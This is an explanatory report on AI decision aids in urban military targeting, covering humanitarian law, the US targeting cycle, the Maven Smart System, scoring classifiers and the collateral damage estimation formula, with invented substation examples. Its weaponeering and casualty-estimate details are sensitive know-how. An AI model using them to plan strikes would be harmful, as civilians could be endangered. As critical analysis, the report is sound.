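# Military decision aids and targeting judgements in cities

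## How an attack in a city is planned and what the law asks

A military decision aid is software that gathers or analyses data and offers estimates or recommendations to people who decide on attacks. Armed forces have used such tools since the Vietnam War. Newer ones, known in the literature as "AI decision support systems" (AI-DSS), use machine learning and large language models to combine data from many sources. Public debate about them grew after reports that Israel had used them in Gaza and that both sides had used them in the Russia–Ukraine war. The people who use these tools are still responsible for obeying international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. How far the software's advice shapes their judgement is disputed. The question matters most in cities, where a wrong or incomplete estimate can affect many civilians.

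### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish it from a decision aid by who makes the particular targeting decision. With an autonomous weapon, people decide general matters beforehand, such as which types of target it may attack, and the weapon applies those decisions to particular vehicles or people. With a decision aid, the user interprets the output and makes the particular decision. The use of AI does not distinguish the two, since some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

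An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision aid that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person acts on its output. Safeguards for decision aids therefore depend heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard that output.

The American Patriot air defence system can fall on either side of the line, depending on its setting. In manual mode, a human operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any classification has to follow how a force configures and commands a system.

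A decision aid can also become more autonomous in practice without any change of mode. If an operator approves every recommendation within seconds and has no means of checking it, the human selection is little more than a formality. For this reason, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the common view that these systems merely assist. They argue from Israel's reported practice since October 2023 that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Because they rely on published reports of what the systems do, their evidence supports the general risk better than it shows how any one officer reached a decision.

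### The targeting cycle

Most planned strikes come out of the targeting cycle, a staff process in which a force repeatedly sets aims, develops targets, chooses weapons, attacks and assesses the result. Armed forces divide the cycle up differently, but the American version is public in unusual detail and NATO's is similar. The main open text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Online access to current US joint publications requires a military access card, according to a chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025), but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same names for the six phases as the 2018 text.

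1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The commander states what the operation should achieve, sets priorities among targets, and says who may approve what. Staff also choose the measures by which they will later judge success.

2. Target development and prioritization. Analysts study the adversary as a set of connected systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. Electricity appears in the doctrine as an example, because a power system may run the railways that carry military supplies. Validated targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions attach to attacking them. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools and other protected places. From the target lists staff draw up a ranking for a given period, often longer than the available forces can work through.

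3. Capabilities analysis. Staff ask what would disable each target, match weapons to it and estimate the effects. Here they produce the collateral damage estimate, a forecast, made before an attack, of the civilian harm it will directly cause. The doctrine also directs them to identify "first-, second-, and higher-order effects", and it mentions the cost of restoring damaged infrastructure after the war among the more distant ones.

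4. Commander's decision and force assignment. Planners assign aircraft, artillery or other means to targets and present a plan, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. The collateral damage estimate accompanies the weapon options at this point. If the expected harm exceeds criteria that the regional command has set, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

5. Mission planning and force execution. The units that will carry out the attack plan it in detail. They confirm that the target is what and where the file says, and that attacking it still serves the objective.

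6. Combat assessment. Analysts compare the result with the intention, and may recommend a second strike. What they learn goes into the next round.

The phases overlap, and staff often go back to an earlier one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the decision to authorize a strike that may kill or injure civilians "will not be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". This wording rules out basing the decision on an estimate alone, but leaves open how much weight a commander may give one.

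The time staff have to plan an attack varies enormously. In deliberate targeting, they already know that a target exists and plan an action against it, either for a set time or to be ready on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are found, or become available, during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Staff sometimes have only minutes to act. The steps in dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, sensors detect something, establish its identity and location, and follow it. In the "target" step, staff have to check the legal restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may go through nearly the whole sequence by itself.

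The same general intelligence standards apply to both kinds of strike, but the doctrine allows staff to know a target in less detail when they have to act fast. It treats a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Staff have to judge what is enough, and under time pressure they have the least opportunity to look for what is missing.

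### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The fullest written version of the rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its basic rule, called distinction, is that attackers may direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and places of worship when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them.

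The proportionality rule applies when a lawful target has civilians in or around it. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no numerical limit and no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. How many expected deaths would be excessive depends on how much advantage is anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack, so an attacker who expected excessive harm and went ahead has broken the rule even if everyone survived.

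Article 57 adds precautions in attack, and it begins with a general duty: in all military operations, forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Because this duty covers operations as a whole, it arguably reaches the way a force sets up and tests its software, long before anyone has a particular target in mind. More specific duties follow for "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

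- They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the law permits attacking it.
- They must take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" so as to avoid incidental civilian harm, or at any rate minimize it.
- They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate.

The Article also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would offer a similar advantage, they must choose the attack they expect to endanger civilians least.

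The words "plan or decide" put some of these duties on staff officers as well as on the commander who signs. The law therefore covers an analyst who passes on a machine's nomination without checking it. Queguiner notes in a review of Article 57 for the *International Review of the Red Cross* that feasibility limits what the law can demand of either of them. When they joined the treaty, some states declared that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Their declarations appear with *Protocol additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a copy of the text kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. On that reading, better tools can raise the standard, because a check that was impractical with paper maps may be feasible for a force that can run it in a few seconds.

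Precautions and proportionality are separate tests. Planners judge proportionality by the harm they still expect after taking feasible precautions. A proportionate attack can still be unlawful if using a smaller bomb or attacking at a different hour would have achieved the same result with fewer casualties.

Lawyers judge these decisions by what a "reasonable commander" would have concluded, meaning a competent commander acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. The phrase does not occur in the Protocol, but it fits the treaty's forward-looking words, "expected" and "anticipated". The standard protects a commander whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. It gives much less protection to one who ignored reports he could have consulted, since honest belief alone is not sufficient. Experience, training and the pressure of the moment also count, so two reasonable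 commanders may disagree about the same strike. When a commander uses a decision aid, its output becomes part of the information available. The commander then has to judge the software's reliability as well as the target, and lawyers disagree about which parts of that judgement a person may hand over.

### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. Palestine joined on 2 April 2014, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2014). So of the two states concerned in Gaza, only Palestine is a party. When Israel and the United States have fought Iran, the treaty itself has not bound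 any of the three.

States outside the Protocol are bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as obligatory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, and that the customary rules cover civil wars as well as wars between states. This matters in Somalia, where the government and its foreign partners are fighting an armed group and the Protocol, a treaty for international conflicts, would not ordinarily apply. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2016) also describes rules in the Protocol as custom, and notes that American negotiators participated fully in drafting the treaty, which their government later declined to ratify. Distinction, proportionality and the main precautions therefore apply widely. However, custom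 has no single agreed text, and a state outside the treaty can accept a rule while contesting its details.

### Why cities are harder

The same rules apply in a desert and in a city, but the facts they depend on are much harder to establish in a city. Many people live close to any possible target, so a small error in aim or identification can put a bomb into a home. During bombardment, families shelter in basements and stairwells, where a drone overhead cannot detect them, and displaced people may crowd into a building that older records list as empty. Even when sensors detect few people, many more may be present.

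A bridge, a telephone exchange or an electrical substation may serve both an army and a neighbourhood. Writers on the subject call these dual-use objects, but the Protocol has no such category. An object that passes the two tests in Article 52 is a military objective, however many civilians rely on it, and the protection of those civilians then depends on proportionality and precautions. Services also depend on one another. Pumps need electricity, hospitals need electricity and water, and repair crews need passable roads, so harm can spread well beyond the people near the explosion.

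The ICRC's *Explosive Weapons With Wide Area Effects* (2022) traces the danger of these weapons to technical features that spread effects beyond the target: a large explosive charge, inaccurate delivery, or many munitions fired at once over an area. Guidance solves only part of the problem, because a large bomb that lands exactly where the crew aimed it still sends blast and fragments into the buildings next door. Drawing on its work in more than fifteen conflict settings, the ICRC reports that civilians make up the overwhelming majority of casualties when forces use such weapons in populated areas, and that damage to water, power and health services can lead to disease and displacement. The ICRC is campaigning for armed forces to avoid these weapons in cities. Its field observations cannot give a casualty rate per strike, but they do establish a pattern that recurs across very different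 wars.

### An invented case: the substation

Suppose an army is fighting for a city and its analysts, with help from a decision aid, have identified an electrical substation as a possible target. One line from it supplies an enemy command post in the basement of an office building. Another supplies the pumps that bring water to a district of 80,000 people, including its hospital. A six-storey apartment block stands across the street from the substation. The pumping station has enough emergency fuel to run for about two days. The command post also has a generator, but the attackers don't know how much fuel is left.

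Whether the substation is a military objective depends first on what its electricity does for the command post. If losing power would silence the enemy's communications during an assault, the substation probably meets both tests in Article 52. If the command post's generator can run for a month, the advantage of cutting the power may be too slight or too speculative to count as definite. Article 54 protects drinking water installations against attacks made for the specific purpose of denying civilians their water. The attacker here wants only to cut off the command post, so the district's protection rests mainly on the rules of proportionality and precautions.

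The planners could bomb the transformers, which would black out both users and might take months to repair. They could try to cut only the line to the command post, which would take a smaller strike, but one that is easier to get wrong and leaves damage the enemy can repair sooner. Or they could attack the command post itself and leave the substation alone, if they know enough about who else is in the office building. Each option changes both the military advantage and the danger to civilians. People in the apartment block face blast and fragments at once, while the district may lose its water two days later. How far that later harm should count in the legal balance is contested.

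With a week to prepare, the staff could consult an electrical engineer, look for signs of fuel deliveries to the generator, and ask whether the pumps have another supply. Suppose instead that a drone spots a senior enemy commander entering the command post, and the attacking side expects the visit to last twenty minutes. The same substation comes up as a target of opportunity. The decision aid can redraw its map and propose a weapon almost immediately, but the staff still don't know how much fuel the generator has, and they may not reach the engineer in time.

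## What decision aids compute at each stage of targeting

In the substation case, when the enemy commander walks into the command post, the attackers' software can offer a map, a target and a weapon almost at once. These come from several programs, which go wrong in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about the military should name the specific system instead of using the general term, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another.

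Older decision aids follow rules that a programmer wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer. Machine learning systems derive their rules from examples. Developers supply many labelled cases, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because nobody writes down what a tank looks like, there is no faulty rule to look up when the software labels a bus as a tank. Current platforms contain both kinds of program.

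### The Maven Smart System

The best documented platform is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and support targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrow aim of finding objects in drone video. Google worked on the project at first but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the platform. Project Maven also produces image recognition software, whose results feed into the Maven Smart System.

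Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Most public knowledge of how Maven works comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, officials who favour it, and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on all three in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* These sources describe the screens in some detail but give much less information about how often the software is wrong.

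### Merging data from many sensors

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Radar, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports came in different formats on separate systems, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems.

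Merging software converts each record to a common format with a place and a time, then estimates which records describe the same thing. It may combine a radar track, a phone signal and a vehicle in a drone video into one entry. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS reports that the number has since risen significantly. The user sees a single map with layers to switch on and off. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform, reports that the map's contents also depend on the user's role and security clearance. MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, can send an alert whenever the data meet a rule the user has set.

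A typical error is a wrong match. If the software attaches an intercepted call to the wrong phone or the wrong flat, every later step relies on the mistaken match. Records can also go out of date, as when a barracks becomes a clinic. Unless the display shows the age of each record, a five-year-old entry looks much like one from this morning. Merging reports can also make weak evidence look strong. When two agencies pass on the same informant's report, the map may show two sources in agreement.

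### Finding objects and changes in images

An object detector takes a satellite picture or a frame of video and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image to pick out edges and textures and combine these, layer by layer, into larger shapes. Developers train detectors on large numbers of images in which people have already marked the objects. The confidence scores are useful for ranking detections, but they can be read as probabilities only if developers have checked and adjusted them on images like those the force is now collecting. About nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 should then be right.

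Maven marks a detected object on screen with a yellow box. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a base in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, suggested an old tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Detectors are attractive mainly because they can cover so much material. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Detectors also sometimes find what people miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an early raid in which a Maven algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

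Detectors reproduce faults in their training data. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label images. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the labelling, with varying success. Labelling problems persist, although the agency that oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

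Performance also drops when conditions differ from those in training. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognize tanks, could not distinguish intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, and missed objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images of Russian columns and had companies retrain the software, sometimes overnight, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The corps later passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in one day. Detectors may therefore be least reliable during a force's first days in an unfamiliar region, when it is most likely to want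 fast targeting.

Published accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after trials in the Middle East began. Kraus, following Manson, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two figures may come from different places and dates, and they may also measure different things. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but more than half of its detections are wrong. The Maven team also had no baseline for human performance, so it struggled to tell whether the algorithms did better or worse than people.

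Change detection compares images of the same place at different times, or compares a new image with what is normal there, and shows the user the areas that differ as an alert or a highlighted patch. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The software detects the trucks but has no information about their purpose. Aid deliveries, a market day or a change in the weather can also trigger an alert. In the substation case, a series of images might reveal fuel lorries at the command post, which would help the staff judge how long its generator could run.

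### Routines, connections and scores

Pattern-of-life analysis combines phone locations, camera footage and drone tracks from days or weeks to show where a person or vehicle usually goes, when, and with whom. The user may see lines on a map, a timeline, or an alert when a phone crosses a boundary drawn around a site. The method can go wrong by assuming that a phone is always with its owner, or that people who travel the same route have the same purpose. For example, a baker who delivers to a barracks every morning leaves much the same track as a soldier who reports there.

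Link analysis turns calls, contacts and social media connections into a diagram of who knows whom. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that a system may flag people over remote or irrelevant links, such as having gone to the same school as a fighter.

Scoring software condenses all this evidence into one number. The fictional army in the Airwars story scores each resident from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing force, and the system classifies everyone who scores 7 or above as a member. A man named Christo scores 7. The analyst's screen lists the evidence: social media posts, the proportion of his online contacts who belong to the opposing force, six phone calls to its members, and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

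Airwars based the story on technology that it says advanced militaries already use, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Scoring individuals is not on Palantir's list of Maven's main capabilities, which CSIS reproduces, though the list is not exhaustive. Israel's Lavender is the best-known system reported to score individuals.

Scores of this kind can come from decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, such as whether they made more than five calls to known members. A "random forest" combines the results of many trees. It must be trained on people whom analysts have already classified as fighters or civilians, so it reproduces the analysts' assumptions. If most of the known fighters are young men from two districts, young men from those districts will tend to score highly whatever they do. Viveros Álvarez writes that, at the extreme, a system may treat all civilian men as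 combatants. Software can score buildings in the same way. If a building's score depends partly on who enters it, misclassifying one tenant can distort the score for the whole building.

### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

When fighters make up a small share of the population, even a classifier with low error rates can produce a list that consists mostly of civilians. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. If a classifier catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, its list will contain 18,000 fighters and 49,000 civilians.

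- It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters and misses 2,000.
- It also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 other adults.
- The list therefore has 67,000 names, and about 27% of them belong to fighters.

In general, if b is the proportion of fighters in the population (the base rate), s the proportion of fighters the classifier catches, and f the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

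With b = 0.02, s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, this comes to 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27%. The developer could still truthfully call the classifier 95% accurate, since it sorts about 949,000 of the million adults correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on where a force uses the tool. Among 1,000 people at a military camp, half of them fighters, the same classifier would flag 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about 95% of its flags would be right. In a region where only one adult in a thousand is a fighter, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. A test at the camp would therefore greatly overstate how often the tool's flags are right in a city.

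Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person goes on the list. A higher threshold keeps more civilians off the list but also leaves off more fighters. The table shows four invented settings for the original million adults.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Fighters as share of list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 19,400 | 600 | 147,000 | 12% |
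| Medium (the example above) | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| High | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,900 | 71% |
| Very high | 6,000 | 14,000 | 490 | 92% |

Moving the setting from medium to high removes 44,100 civilians from the list but misses another 6,000 fighters. The right setting depends on how much danger to civilians a force will accept to find one more fighter, which statistics cannot determine. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define doubt as a percentage.

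Developers may supply a default threshold, but a military can set its own through its orders and rules of engagement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. An analyst who receives only the names above the threshold may not know what the threshold is. If commanders ask for more targets, lowering the threshold will provide them without any change to the software, but the additional names will on average be less likely to belong to fighters.

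Not everyone who is flagged is attacked, and a good second check makes the list much more accurate. If reviewers used separate evidence with the same error rates, 16,200 fighters and 2,450 civilians would remain, and 87% of the list would be fighters. This calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently. If reviewers look at the same phone records that produced the score, the second check may add very little.

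The example also assumes that someone knows the error rates. In a real war there is no complete and reliable list of fighters to test a classifier against, so developers have to measure it against earlier intelligence judgements, some of which are wrong.

### Matching targets to weapons

Once a user has accepted a target, the software can help choose the means of attack. Its inputs include the target's location and type, and the position, weapons and fuel of friendly forces. Maven's algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel needs, orders the strike, and watches its effects through the same feeds. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a critical opinion piece, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying "left click, right click, left click" as he moves a detection into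 this process.

Some of the work is ordinary arithmetic, such as checking whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target. Weaponeering software, which estimates what a given weapon would do to a given target, has a longer history than machine learning. Errors come from stale information about friendly forces, a wrong description of the target, and the choice of ranking criteria. If the formula ranks options by speed, the fastest comes first, even if a slower aircraft carries a smaller bomb. In the substation case, cutting only the line to the command post might rank low because it takes longer to arrange. The pumps' two-day fuel supply would affect the ranking only if someone had made it a criterion. Maven can display information about civilians in the area, but a ranking by time, distance and fuel leaves them out, so staff have to estimate casualties separately.

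The steps after approval can also run automatically. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports from conversations with the company in 2026 that once a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. A person still chooses the target, but the quality of that choice would then depend on how much information fits on a small screen.

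### Language models in targeting staffs

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage in a likely way. It can answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. Targeting staffs have a lot of this work. US officials say they use Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day.

Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe several language tools within Maven. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another feature lets users search a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The user generally types a question in ordinary language and reads a written answer. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked about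 battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and advanced parts of the plan from the same window.

Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also go through thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. According to Manson, language models sped up the work that leads to a decision in the Iran war but did not find targets in images.

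Language models sometimes invent facts, and they can mistranslate dialect or miss context. In the Airwars story, a machine translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon" and sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A model summarizing a long report may also leave out the one line that mentions families have moved into the building. These errors are harder to notice than a bad detection. A person can see that a yellow box surrounds a rock, but a false summary can be as fluent as a true one, and checking it means reading the documents it was meant to save the reader from reading.

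It is unclear how much language models have sped up attacks. An anonymous official told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. ESG Dive reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, in a declaration for a lawsuit over a data centre in Mississippi, said the integration of xAI's Grok model into Maven had "enabled" US forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Other officials credit Maven as a whole with nearly the same figure. According to CSIS, Maven's language tools used Anthropic's Claude up to that time. Anthropic has since been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk and required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military products. None of these statements separates the language model's contribution from that of the sensors, the other software or the number of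 aircraft available.

### Twenty staff instead of two thousand

The most widely quoted figure about Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, approving and firing at targets. Probasco reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with a cell of about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023.

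The comparison is evidence that software can replace much of the labour of collecting data, passing messages and obtaining approvals. It does not measure accuracy, since it includes no rate of wrongly identified targets and no estimate of civilian harm. The corps was also working in exercises against practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. CSIS cites the comparison as a productivity gain and separately asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the staff numbers are not evidence for that second claim. The figure of 20 leaves out many people whose work those 20 relied on, including those who labelled the training images and the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build the system.

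Kahn and colleagues later described Probasco's comparison of staff numbers as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting. Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, reports a different comparison by Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led the corps's work on Maven. He said staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. That figure concerns planning a whole campaign, not handling urgent targets.

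The exercises showed that experienced users can catch some failures. Soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Such checks take time, and Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people had to meet that goal by itself, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's work.

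## Estimating immediate civilian harm and the use of numerical limits

A weapon ranking does not include a casualty figure. In the US military, that figure comes from the collateral damage estimate, which a trained analyst can produce by hand with a worksheet and tables. The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A newer version is secret, but an August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists a casualty worksheet and tables of weapon effects among its materials.

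Analysts use software to apply the method, although US Central Command told Defense Daily that the method itself is neither an algorithm nor a computer program. The Pentagon has since built one of the main tools into a larger program that automates more of the work. The software speeds up the arithmetic, but the result still depends on the tables and on what the analysts know about the buildings nearby.

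### From a weapon's radius to a number of casualties

The analysis has five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up a radius for the weapon and draws it around the target. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside the line, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific data and places tighter restrictions on how the force may use the weapon.

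- Level 1 uses one large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst also confirms that someone has identified the target, and checks for civilian uses and chemical hazards.
- Level 2 uses a general radius for precision-guided weapons.
- Level 3 uses the radius of a particular warhead, including unguided bombs and artillery shells.
- Level 4 takes account of how the nearby buildings are constructed. For bombs, it normally requires a delayed fuze, so that the explosion happens underground or inside the target and the earth or walls absorb the fragments.
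- Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties.

A "low" result does not rule out casualties. At the first three levels, the threshold is the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the threshold is less than 1% structural damage, because people indoors are hurt mostly by collapsing walls and debris.

At level 5 the analyst applies this formula to each affected building:

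casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The affected floor area is the building's total floor area multiplied by the fraction inside the hazard line. The number of people comes from a table that lists kinds of building, such as apartments, schools and hospitals, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor has only two values. For a building near a precision-guided bomb, it is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings and rounds up the total.

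In the substation case, the target serves civilians as well as the enemy, so the analyst has to go to level 5 whatever the earlier levels show. Suppose nobody works at the substation itself. The six-storey apartment block across the street measures 100 feet by 50, which gives 30,000 square feet of floor, and a quarter of it falls within the outer half of the radius. With an invented density of four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimates are:

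- Night: 7.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 7.5, rounded up to 8.
- Day: 7.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 3.75, rounded up to 4.

If the planners shift the aimpoint so that one corner of the block falls within the inner half, the factor becomes 1 and the night estimate rises to 30, even if the affected area hardly changes. Small choices about where to aim and when to attack can change the estimate by several times. This makes the method useful for finding a less harmful option, but it also gives planners several ways to lower the estimate.

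### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". The method assumes that the weapon works as designed and lands where it should. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It also omits secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel. In other respects the method errs towards caution, by rounding up the radii and using a standard maximum density for each activity, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

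Leaving out secondary explosions mattered in Hawija, Iraq, where the US-led coalition bombed an Islamic State bomb factory. In emails that The Intercept (2022) published, an officer defended the forecast as "perfectly accurate" because the method does not cover such explosions. The analyst may well have followed every step correctly, but the estimate excluded the greatest danger to people living near a bomb factory, which is that its contents will explode.

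*Explosive Weapon Effects* (2017), a technical study by the Geneva demining centre GICHD, concludes that armed forces should be able to predict weapon effects fairly well in open terrain but know less about them in built-up areas. Streets and walls can channel and reflect a blast, and buildings add fragments of glass, brick and concrete. Some forces can model these effects, but only imperfectly. The US tables mostly assume rolling ground and soft soil.

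The occupancy figures can be just as weak. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census data. The worksheet counts casualties near the explosion, with separate calculations for hazards such as toxic releases and floods. In the substation case, it would therefore also leave out the 80,000 people who depend on the pumps.

When time is short, an air controller, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a simpler estimate in the field, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase the risk. They also note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which calculations of blast and occupancy cannot correct.

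### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018, US staff compared the casualty estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which appeared in the rules of engagement for each operation. If the estimate exceeded this value, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority. In the substation example, a value of 5 would have produced the instruction "day attack only", because the estimate was 4 by day and 8 at night. Officers and journalists usually describe the value as a number of deaths, although the Joint Chiefs' definition of a casualty includes the injured.

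The value determined who had to approve an attack, not whether the attack was lawful. An attack expected to kill four civilians could be excessive if the target were a single sentry, while one expected to kill twenty might be lawful if it prevented a massacre.

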